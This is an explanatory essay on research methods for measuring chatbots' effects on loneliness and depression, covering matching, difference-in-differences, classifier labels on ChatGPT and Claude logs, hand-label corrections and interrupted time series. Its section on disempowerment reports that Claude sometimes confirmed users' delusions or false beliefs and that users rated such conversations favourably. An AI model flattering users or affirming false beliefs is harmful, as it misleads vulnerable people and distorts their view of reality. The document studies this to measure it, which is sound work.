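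Chatbots may still relieve depression. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention in a three-week randomised trial. Depressive symptoms fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the group without one. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it should affect all three groups equally.

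### Matching and difference-in-differences

Without random assignment, a researcher has to find a comparison group in the old records. A common method is propensity-score matching. The researcher uses information recorded before anyone started to estimate each person's probability of going on to use a chatbot, which is called the propensity score. The researcher then sorts people into groups with similar scores, discards groups with hardly any users or non-users, and checks that users and non-users in each remaining group have similar records. The researcher then compares users with non-users within each group and averages the differences, usually giving more weight to groups with more users.

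In the earlier example of 2,000 people, those who scored 60 for loneliness had a 60 percent chance of being heavy users, and those who scored 40 had a 20 percent chance. If someone had recorded these scores in advance, matching would compare heavy with light users separately at propensities of 0.6 and 0.2. Heavy and light users do not differ within either group, so the spurious gap of 8.3 points would disappear. But matching balances only what the records contain. If people's old posts don't show how shy they are, users may still be shyer than the non-users they are matched with.

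Difference-in-differences can deal with some of what the records leave out. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among users:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a group of new users has the same loneliness scores as the woman in the example, and a comparison group starts out slightly less lonely.

| | Before | After | Change |
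|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Comparison group | 52 | 45 | −7 |

The estimated effect is −5 − (−7) = +2, so the chatbot left its users 2 points lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The comparison group began 3 points lower, but this doesn't affect the estimate because a constant difference between the groups cancels out. Shyness also cancels out, even if nobody measured it, as long as it adds the same amount to a person's loneliness before and after.

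The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, the users' average would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did. Here, that means users would have fallen by 7 points, to 48. If they would instead have fallen by 9 points, to 46, because they started at a low point, the true effect is +4. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe how the users would have changed without the chatbot. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the start date. If they did, the assumption is more plausible.

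Even if users and non-users followed similar trends over the previous year, comparing them can be misleading if people turn to chatbots after a sudden setback. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people who enrolled in job training had usually seen their earnings fall shortly beforehand. Their earnings might well have recovered without the training, so comparing them with workers whose earnings hadn't fallen would exaggerate its benefits. A break-up just before someone downloads a companion app could distort a chatbot study in the same way. It helps to take the "before" measurement over a longer period, so that one bad month counts for less, and to look separately at the last few weeks before people started using the chatbot.

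### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Replika, a companion chatbot launched in 2017. They searched posts from January 2023 to February 2025 in the largest Replika forum on Reddit, where 10,643 people had posted, and identified 3,451 who wrote phrases like "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the start of their exposure, then collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

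Yuan and colleagues used three comparison groups. The first had posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second had posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant. The third came from forums about films and cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants. Since these people had no start date, the researchers gave each of them a placebo date, matching the spread of dates over time to that of the Replika users.

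They matched people on posting frequency, word use, and how often their earlier posts expressed loneliness, depression and other symptoms. They sorted people into 100 groups by propensity score and kept the 70 that had enough people of each kind, which left 1,984 Replika users. Matching reduced the largest difference between users and comparison groups on any recorded characteristic from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. This meets their limit of 0.25 SD, though many researchers prefer 0.1.

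Classifiers labelled posts as expressing loneliness or symptoms of mental illness, though such labels contain errors. A difference-in-differences regression then compared changes in the share of posts with each label. The table gives the change among Replika users relative to each comparison group, in percentage points.

| Posts expressing | vs chatbot forums | vs voice-assistant forums | vs other forums |
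|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal ideation | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

Other results were mixed. Replika users wrote more about other people relative to all three groups, which Yuan and colleagues consider a good sign. The intensity of their grief-related language rose relative to the two groups interested in technology, but not significantly relative to the third. Their posting frequency fell relative to people in the chatbot forums but rose relative to people in the voice-assistant forums, so the direction of that effect depends on the comparison group. In interviews with 18 companion-chatbot users, people described feeling heard and gaining confidence, but one said Replika was enough and they no longer saw the need for friends.

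The increases in distress are consistent across comparison groups, but the start dates are a serious weakness because a person may use Replika for a long time before posting about it. In one post that the paper paraphrases, a user looks back on a year with a Replika called Angel, while in another, someone asks whether the app is worth the cost. If the first user had never posted in a Replika forum before, the whole "before" year would fall within the period of use, and the supposed baseline would already include any harm or benefit from the first few months. If Replika made someone 2 points lonelier in the first six months and had no further effect, and they first posted after a year and a half, difference-in-differences would show no effect.

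Late dates would therefore tend to hide an effect of starting to use Replika, but the true harm isn't necessarily larger than the estimates. People may join a forum because something has changed, such as a growing attachment to their Replika or a falling-out with a friend. In February 2023, the company abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, which caused widespread distress among users. For anyone who first came to the forums to complain about it, the "after" year would include that distress. Yuan and colleagues' estimates are closer to the effect of joining a Replika forum, together with whatever led people to join. They could get nearer to the effect of starting to use the app by restricting the analysis to people whose posts show they had only just installed it.

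Matching may have added its own bias. The share of lonely posts barely changed among Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups, and that fall accounts for most of the estimated effect. Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield showed in 2018 that matching on earlier values of the outcome can produce this pattern. People chosen from a film forum, for example, may have to be unusually lonely for that forum to resemble Replika users. Some of them will have been having a bad year, and as they return to normal, the Replika users appear to get worse by comparison. This could explain part of the result for loneliness. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before, which would not necessarily reveal the problem. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured confounders such as offline life events.

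### Following people from first use

Drug researchers have long had to deal with patients who were taking a medicine before a study began. In 2003 the epidemiologist Wayne Ray recommended "new-user designs", which include only people who are just starting a drug and follow all of them from then on, even those who soon stop. For example, studies that compared current users of hormone therapy after the menopause with non-users had suggested that it protected women against heart disease, but a large randomised trial found a higher risk, especially in the first year. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were unlikely to appear among the long-term users in the earlier studies. When Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of those studies in 2008, following women from when they started and allowing for the time since menopause, most of the disagreement with the trial disappeared.

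People who feel worse after using a chatbot can also stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people start, and the chatbot makes 300 of them 10 points lonelier and the other 700 two points less lonely. On average, it makes them 1.6 points lonelier. If 250 of the people it harmed then quit, a study of the remaining 750 would find that it had made them 1.2 points less lonely on average, even if the researchers knew how lonely each person would have been without it.

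Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed a second time, 108 had stopped using it within about a year. Those who had made it a larger part of their lives were more likely to continue, with nearly twice the odds for each standard deviation of extra intensity. Recruiting only current users at the end of that year would have missed about a quarter of these people and underrepresented lighter users.

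The four-week Ash study recruited new users but lost many of the benefits of doing so, because it included only people who completed the second questionnaire in the app. On average, they had used Ash on almost 18 of the 28 days and were more engaged than a random sample of Ash users. Van Swearingen and colleagues note that people could have left because they felt particularly bad or because they felt well enough to stop. A developer could avoid much of this problem by asking for an email address at sign-up and sending the later survey to everyone, including people who no longer open the app.

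People who sign up but never really start are an imperfect comparison group. They also decided to seek help, but some may have been too depressed to keep up with an app. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active Ash users with people who registered but stayed inactive, and finds that active users reported better mental and physical health and functioned better at work. But it surveyed both groups only once, and it rightly warns against a causal reading. A survey at registration would allow a difference-in-differences analysis of the same two groups.

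A more general way to avoid these mistakes is for researchers to write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it with existing data. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) explains that this method, called target trial emulation, requires them to specify who is eligible, what the treatments are, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up begins and how they will analyse the outcome. It can expose a badly chosen start date, but it does not correct for unmeasured differences between the groups.

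Perlis, Gunning and colleagues have studied AI use and depression with and without this method. Without it, in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), they surveyed 20,847 people once and found that daily users of AI had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. With it, in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), they used repeated surveys from June 2024 to January 2025. People who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up than others on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. If scores have an SD of about 6 points, the upper end of that interval is a harm of only about 0.1 SD. The team said that confounding may have produced the earlier cross-sectional findings, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's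 *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

That seems plausible, but the emulated trial did not follow people from first use. Its frequent users already used AI often at the first survey, so, as in the Character.AI study, their starting scores could already include harm from earlier use. The comparison group would have included people who had tried AI, felt worse and given it up. Only 16.3 percent of the 19,099 participants returned for a later survey. The result is therefore evidence against a large average effect of continued frequent use over a few months, but much weaker evidence about what happened to people when they started.

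## What can classifier labels on chat logs show?

Chat logs cover everyone who uses a product, whereas surveys and old records cover only a small share of users, many of whom drop out before a study ends. There are millions of conversations, too many for people to read, and most users would not want a stranger to read theirs. Developers therefore use classifiers, which are models that label conversations, for example as showing distress or emotional reliance. Most classifiers are now language models with written instructions. One OpenAI classifier checks whether a message from the chatbot contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie" and outputs yes, no or unsure.

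Counting labels is a good way to find out what people talk about with chatbots. Inferring an effect on wellbeing from the counts is much harder.

### The large studies of ChatGPT and Claude

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers that run in two stages. Five broad classifiers check whether a conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence. If one gives a positive result, the narrower classifiers linked to it check for specific cues, such as a user expressing affection for ChatGPT. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content.

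The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen users with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often. But most of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, a group that an average across all users would hide. For a few people, these cues appeared in more than half of their conversations.

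In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many people show signs of a crisis.

| Possible sign of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI described all these figures as initial estimates that might change materially. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the rate for users has not changed since October 2025, about 1.5 million people now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

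Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 were affective. In these conversations, people talk to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as relationship advice, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent. To check the labels, three people hand-labelled 100 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Claude's labels matched theirs 84 percent of the time on the type of conversation and 90 percent on whether Claude had pushed back against the user.

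*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler harm, disempowerment. It considers a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the team measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could push someone in one of these directions. For instance, a conversation has severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality if Claude confirms their belief in a government plot against them.

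The team took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Anthropic reports severe ratings for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

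### From what people type to how they are

A label describes what somebody typed, which may be a poor guide to how they feel. A suicidal person may ask only for help with a spreadsheet. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for vulnerability were long roleplays about fictional characters who harmed themselves or had panic attacks, and it was unclear whether these reflected the users' own lives. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A classifier can match a human reader perfectly and still have poor construct validity, because the human reader also sees only the text.

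Logs also contain nothing about people who are not chatting. Suppose that 1,500 of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, which is 0.15 percent. A new model then responds so coldly that 500 of them leave. The rate falls by a third, to 0.10 percent, although nobody feels any better. It would fall by as much if 500 people had recovered and no longer wanted to talk about suicide. To tell which had happened, the developer would have to contact the people who left. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem finding users who regretted following Claude's advice. They could identify only those who came back and mentioned it in the same conversation, so they think their figures are probably too low.

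Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show what caused their distress. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15 percent, but it means that any product with a billion users will have many who are planning suicide, whatever the product does. OpenAI could have found the same rate whether ChatGPT made some people suicidal, helped people who would otherwise have been in greater danger, or had no effect.

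Emotional attachment to ChatGPT cannot begin before someone uses it, but a classifier label for attachment does not show whether attached users would have been happier if they had never used ChatGPT.

Comparing rates between groups of conversations doesn't solve the problem. In an early sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But in a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT's messages contained more emotional cues in text. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also reports more such cues in text when averaging across messages. The trial used specially configured voices, so its results are not exactly comparable with those from the platform. Still, the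 gap on the platform most likely arose because different people chose voice, or chose it for different conversations, rather than because speaking aloud draws people into a more emotional relationship with ChatGPT.

Following the same users over time also leaves the cause of any change unclear. Phang and colleagues fitted a trend line to each heavy user's daily labels over up to three months. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group showed more and more emotional cues. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something in the users' lives, such as a bereavement, caused the increase.

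### Does a more positive tone show that a conversation helped?

Anthropic also measured how people's tone changed within a conversation. Claude rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, in conversations with at least six messages from the user. Conversations that involved coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice ended slightly more positively than they began, on average, though the most common result was no change. Anthropic suggests that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns, but does not claim that the shifts represent lasting benefits.

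Users' tone would probably become more positive during a conversation even if Claude did nothing for their mood. People who want help usually describe the problem first and discuss possible solutions later, as Anthropic notes in a footnote. They also tend to start these conversations when they are unusually upset, and many would have calmed down within half an hour anyway. Someone who found the advice useless may still end by thanking Claude out of politeness.

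A developer could estimate how much these habits contribute by running the same analysis on conversations about an unrelated topic, such as broken spreadsheet formulas. People also start those with a complaint and often end them with thanks. If tone improves just as much there, the improvement in counselling conversations is not evidence of emotional support. This comparison is a negative control, like asking about depression before ChatGPT's release.

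A more serious flaw in the measure itself is that Anthropic instructed the classifier to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion that the user expresses. The instructions include the example of someone who feels "such peace" when thinking about death, which the classifier should rate as positive. A suicidal person who became calm after deciding to go ahead with suicide would therefore count as having improved.

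Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude also gave above-average ratings, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Ratings fell below average only when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or judgments, which they often regretted. If tone follows approval, it will be more positive in conversations where Claude confirms a delusion.

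The result provides some evidence against the common fear of downward spirals. If conversations with Claude often caused them, the average would probably have fallen, or there would have been a second cluster of conversations that ended much worse than they began. Anthropic looked for such a cluster and didn't find one. But the study could easily have missed rare spirals. If 1 in 1,000 of its 131,484 affective conversations had ended in despair, those roughly 130 conversations would be too few to show up in a chart of the whole distribution.

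### Why most alarms can be false

Classifier errors matter most when what is being detected is rare. Sensitivity is the share of distressed conversations that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. Suppose 0.1 percent of conversations show real distress, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, which few real classifiers achieve. The middle column of the table shows the results for a million conversations. The right-hand column shows the results for the same users with a new model, whose more emotional style lowers the classifier's specificity to 99.8 percent.

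| In a million conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Show real distress | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 1,899 | 2,898 |
| Observed rate | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Share of flags that are false | 53% | 69% |

With the old model, the observed rate is nearly twice the true rate and about half the flags are false. With the new model, the observed rate rises by about 53 percent, although no user is more distressed than before. A developer who trusted the labels might withdraw a harmless model.

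Mistakes add up further when developers count people or long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of conversations, a person who has 20 conversations in a week has about a 2 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. In the trial with MIT, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as emotional if any message triggered the classifier. They note that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. Without an adjustment, people who have longer conversations would look more emotional even if they weren't.

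In its post on signs of crisis, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, so readers can't work out how many of the 0.15 percent were really planning suicide. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's responses, not whether users were in crisis.

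Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same severity as a human labeller in 74 percent of 350 ratings, and was no more than one level away in 96 percent. These figures show that the ratings are sensible, but they provide little information about the rates of severe cases.

A classifier error of one severity level can greatly change the estimated rate of severe conversations. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential for distorting beliefs and 1 in 1,300 had severe potential. If the classifier rated a tenth of the moderate conversations one level too high, more than half of the conversations it labeled severe would really be moderate.

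The sample was also small. All 350 ratings came from one person reading 50 conversations, which the team chose to over-represent severe cases. The classifier flagged 0.076 percent of ordinary conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so its false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. But if the rate is 0.07 percent, more than nine in ten flags are false, and if it is 0.007 percent, more than nine in ten are correct. Fifty conversations are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. As a rule of thumb, someone who checks *n* ordinary conversations and finds no false alarms can be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes 3,000 conversations with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes 30,000.

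Missed cases are less of a problem here. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model removed about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe ratings. If it did the same in the main study, the true rates would be only about 14 percent higher than the published ones. But the test used conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The screening model removed 78 percent of those and 93 percent of ordinary traffic, so the two sets differ, and accuracy on one may not carry over to the other. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise estimates.

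### Correcting the count with hand-labelled samples

A developer can do much better by having people label a random sample of conversations and using it to estimate the classifier's mistakes. The oldest method comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for finding the true rate of a disease from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

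With the old model in the example, this gives (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But it is hard to know the specificity precisely enough. Suppose that people check 10,000 conversations that contain no distress and find 10 false alarms. That suggests a specificity of 99.9 percent, but by chance they could easily have found 4 or 16, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.17 percent.

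Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the classifier's average over all the logs and adds a correction from the hand-labelled sample:

estimate = average classifier label in all logs + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

If people labelled 100,000 random conversations in the example, they would find about 100 false alarms and 10 missed cases. The rate based on their labels would be 0.09 percentage points lower than the classifier's, so the corrected estimate would be 0.19 − 0.09, or 0.10 percent. The method works even with a bad classifier, but the correction is larger and less certain.

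How much labour this saves depends on how common the label is. If a fifth of conversations contain requests for personal advice, and the classifier is wrong about 1 in 20 conversations, prediction-powered inference needs only about a third as many hand labels as an estimate that ignores the classifier. In the distress example it saves nothing, because the classifier errs about as often as distress occurs. A refined version gives the classifier less weight when it is unreliable. As with adjusting for a pre-change score, the share of hand labels this version saves equals a squared correlation, in this case between human and classifier labels. In the distress example that is about 0.43, so the developer needs 43 percent fewer hand labels.

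For rare labels, choosing which conversations people read is far more efficient than sampling at random. If the classifier flags 0.19 percent of conversations, and reviewers find real distress in 474 of 1,000 flagged ones, the rate of correctly flagged distress is 0.19 percent × 0.474, or 0.090 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.006 percentage points. The developer still has to look for missed cases among the unflagged conversations, where only about 1 in 10,000 is a missed case. It is more likely to find them if it concentrates on conversations that the classifier nearly flagged.

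Choosing conversations in this way is fine as long as the developer knows the probability with which it picked each one. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses these probabilities to give every conversation a corrected label:

corrected label = classifier label + (human label − classifier label) / probability of being checked

The second term applies only to checked conversations. Suppose people check a random tenth of 1,000 flagged conversations. The 900 unchecked conversations keep the classifier's label of 1, and so do the checked ones that turn out to be real. A checked false alarm gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9, because it also stands in for nine unchecked false alarms. If 47 of the 100 checked conversations are real and 53 are not, the total is 900 + 47 − 477, or 470, which is close to the true number of 474.

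With a corrected label for each conversation, researchers can run a regression, for instance to compare two models or to ask whether distress is more common at night. If they use the classifier's raw labels instead, anything that affects its mistakes can look like a cause of distress.

All three methods treat human labels as the truth, so they can turn the classifier's count into the count a human reader would have produced, but they can't show whether that reader was right about the person. They also need a random sample that people are allowed to read, which privacy makes hard to get. Both Anthropic studies checked their labels on conversations users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. Phang and colleagues used a small set of internal examples. A developer could instead ask randomly chosen users for permission to read a recent conversation, although people with something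 painful to hide would probably refuse more often.

### Checking again whenever the model changes

A correction that was accurate for one model may be wrong for the next, and using it can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the developer in the example keeps using the old specificity of 99.9 percent after releasing the new model. The Rogan-Gladen formula then turns the observed 0.29 percent into a true rate of 0.21 percent. Distress appears to have risen by 53 percent before the correction, but to have more than doubled after it.

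A chatbot's style can affect the labels. In the trial with MIT, Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice triggered the classifiers for ChatGPT's messages more often than the neutral voice did, but the classifiers for users' messages did not show the same pattern. A developer that labelled whole conversations might have concluded that users were becoming more emotional, when most of the change was in what ChatGPT said. Labelling only users' messages helps, although the classifier still needs the chatbot's messages for context.

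A developer could recheck the labels directly by estimating the classifier's specificity under each model. By the sample-size rule given earlier, reliably detecting a fall from 99.9 to 99.8 percent takes about 24,000 hand-labelled conversations per model. Checking flagged conversations takes far less labelling, since about 150 per model are enough to detect the fall in the share of correct flags from 47 percent to 31 percent. Multiplying each share by that model's observed flag rate gives 0.09 percent for both models, so the developer would know that the extra flags were false alarms. The checkers should not know which model a conversation came from. They should also read some unflagged conversations, since a new style could make real distress harder to spot.

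Classifiers also change, and OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep evolving. Developers could address this by running the new classifier on old conversations, if they still have them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited time, so to study trends, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

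In that data, disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Conversations shifted towards riskier subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause. One explanation they offer is that as models improved, fewer people sent feedback about simple failures, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the remaining feedback. Differences in style between models are another possibility. A single classifier rated the whole period, but nobody has shown that it was equally accurate for every model.

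Hand labels can't correct for a change in what people choose to reveal. If a new model asks users how they are feeling, more of them will mention that they are lonely, even if they are no lonelier than before. Human readers would also find loneliness in more conversations, so correcting the classifier with their labels wouldn't remove the increase. Sharma and colleagues think growing comfort with disclosure may be one reason signs of vulnerability became more common.

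### Linking labels to surveys

Developers have to ask users how they feel to find out whether the labels track it. Phang and colleagues gave ChatGPT users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. They could link about 400 respondents, all mainly English speakers, to the labels on their conversations. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often and were more likely to express affection or seek support. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start also tended to show more emotional cues.

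The labels therefore contain some information about people's feelings. But the friendship question was about ChatGPT, not wellbeing, and about 400 volunteers are a small sample for drawing conclusions about hundreds of millions of users. Voice mode was at first available only in the mobile app, but the survey appeared only on the website, so the researchers could not reach people who used ChatGPT only on their phones.

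Linked data can also show how well a label would stand in for a survey. Suppose the share of a person's conversations that show loneliness has a correlation of 0.3 with their score on a loneliness questionnaire. A new model that made people 0.2 SD lonelier would then shift the label by about 0.06 SD. By the usual rule, detecting that shift takes about 4,400 people per group instead of 400, which is easy for a developer that can label millions of conversations. But this calculation assumes that the new model affects the label only by making people lonelier. If the model also encourages people to talk about loneliness, or causes more classifier errors, the label will change for other reasons. A developer should therefore survey some users of both models to check that the label means the same thing for each.

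Unlike the logs, an emailed survey can reach people who have stopped chatting and include questions about other influences, such as a recent break-up. But comparing the survey scores of people who had many emotional conversations with those of people who had few has the same weaknesses as comparing heavy with light users.

### Letting outside researchers in

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human cognition, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

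The researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers into categories, and the researchers saw only each category's description and the number of conversations in it. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, material that might help people misuse Claude, and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings. It has published the data each research team received, after removing or redacting 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the categories in each study.

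This left the researchers free to choose their questions and publish unwelcome answers, but it did not let them check the labels properly. They could test their questions only on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations where people use chatbots more casually. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

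Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several ways the results can mislead. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The software's instructions also favour categories that clearly describe harm, so ordinary agreement with a user can end up in a category called uncritical sycophancy. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It advises researchers not to use the categories to measure how common a harm is.

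The Oxford group's early results on how people feel while using Claude suggest that they are more positive in conversations where Claude is warmer. But according to Anthropic's appendix, the original tests of its software covered only the topics of conversations, not users' emotional states, so the published accuracy figures do not apply to this result. Even if the labels are right, Claude may be warmer in these conversations because the users are friendly.

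The pilot also drew a separate random sample for each study and did not follow users over time, so nobody could tell whether the same people were better or worse off a month later. Outsiders had even less opportunity to check the labels in another arrangement, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an AI research organisation, anonymised information about how real users talk to chatbots about mental health. Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic in an evaluation, published in August 2026, of how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis.

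METR's part of the pilot comes closest to a proper check. METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and found that these estimates correlated with completion times recorded in an earlier study of software developers. An equivalent test for wellbeing would need users to fill in a loneliness or depression questionnaire and let independent researchers compare their answers with the labels on their conversations.

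## What can a time series show when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn?

Companies often change a chatbot for all its users on a single day. Even if nobody measured users before they started, researchers may have months of forum posts, classifier labels or survey answers from before the change. In an interrupted time series, they project the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the change, then compare that with what did happen. The design therefore estimates the effect of the change, or of losing access, and not the effect of starting to use the chatbot.

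### Projecting the old trend forward

Researchers usually fit a segmented regression:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·(time since event)·after + error

Y is the outcome, such as users' average loneliness score in a given week, and "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The coefficient b0 is the starting level, b1 is the weekly trend before the event, b2 is the jump at the event, and b3 is the change in trend afterwards.

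Suppose the average score starts at 20.0 and rises by 0.1 a week, and the company changes its chatbot in week 21. If the old trend had continued, that week's score would have been 20.0 + 0.1 × 21, or 22.1. If the observed score is 23.0, the jump b2 is 0.9. Comparing 23.0 with the average of the previous 20 weeks, which is 21.05, would show a rise of 1.95, but 1.05 of that would have happened without the change.

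If the score then rises by only 0.05 a week, b3 is −0.05. The score is 0.4 above the projection ten weeks after the event and level with it after 18. Without b3, the regression would average the shock and the recovery into a single number.

Estimating the effect of a change this way depends on the old trend being a good guide to what would have happened without it. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (Waken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main assumptions. Researchers have to know the exact date of the change and choose the right shape for the projection. People must not react in advance, and the mix of people must not change in a way that affects the outcome. Nothing else that matters may happen at the same time, and the change has to stay in place.

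Researchers can partly test the projection by choosing a fake date before the real event and estimating the "effect" between the two dates, as Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*. If the outcome already departs from the projection in that period, people may have reacted early, or the projection may be wrong.

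### Why 104 days can be worth only 26

The mood of a forum on Tuesday is usually similar to its mood on Monday. This is called autocorrelation, and it means that each new day adds less information than an independent measurement would. If consecutive days have a correlation of *r*, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, then *n* days are worth about

*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, 104 daily values carry about as much information as 26 independent values.

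The standard error of an average is then twice as large as it would be if the days were independent. A researcher who ignores this and uses the usual 5 percent threshold would get a false alarm about a third of the time. Collecting more posts per day doesn't solve the problem, because one day's bad news can affect a million posts at once. Modelling the dependence between days helps. In simulations by Waken and colleagues with drifting data and no true effect, a model that allowed for the drift indicated an overall effect only 2.3 percent of the time.

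### Forecasting from series the event did not affect

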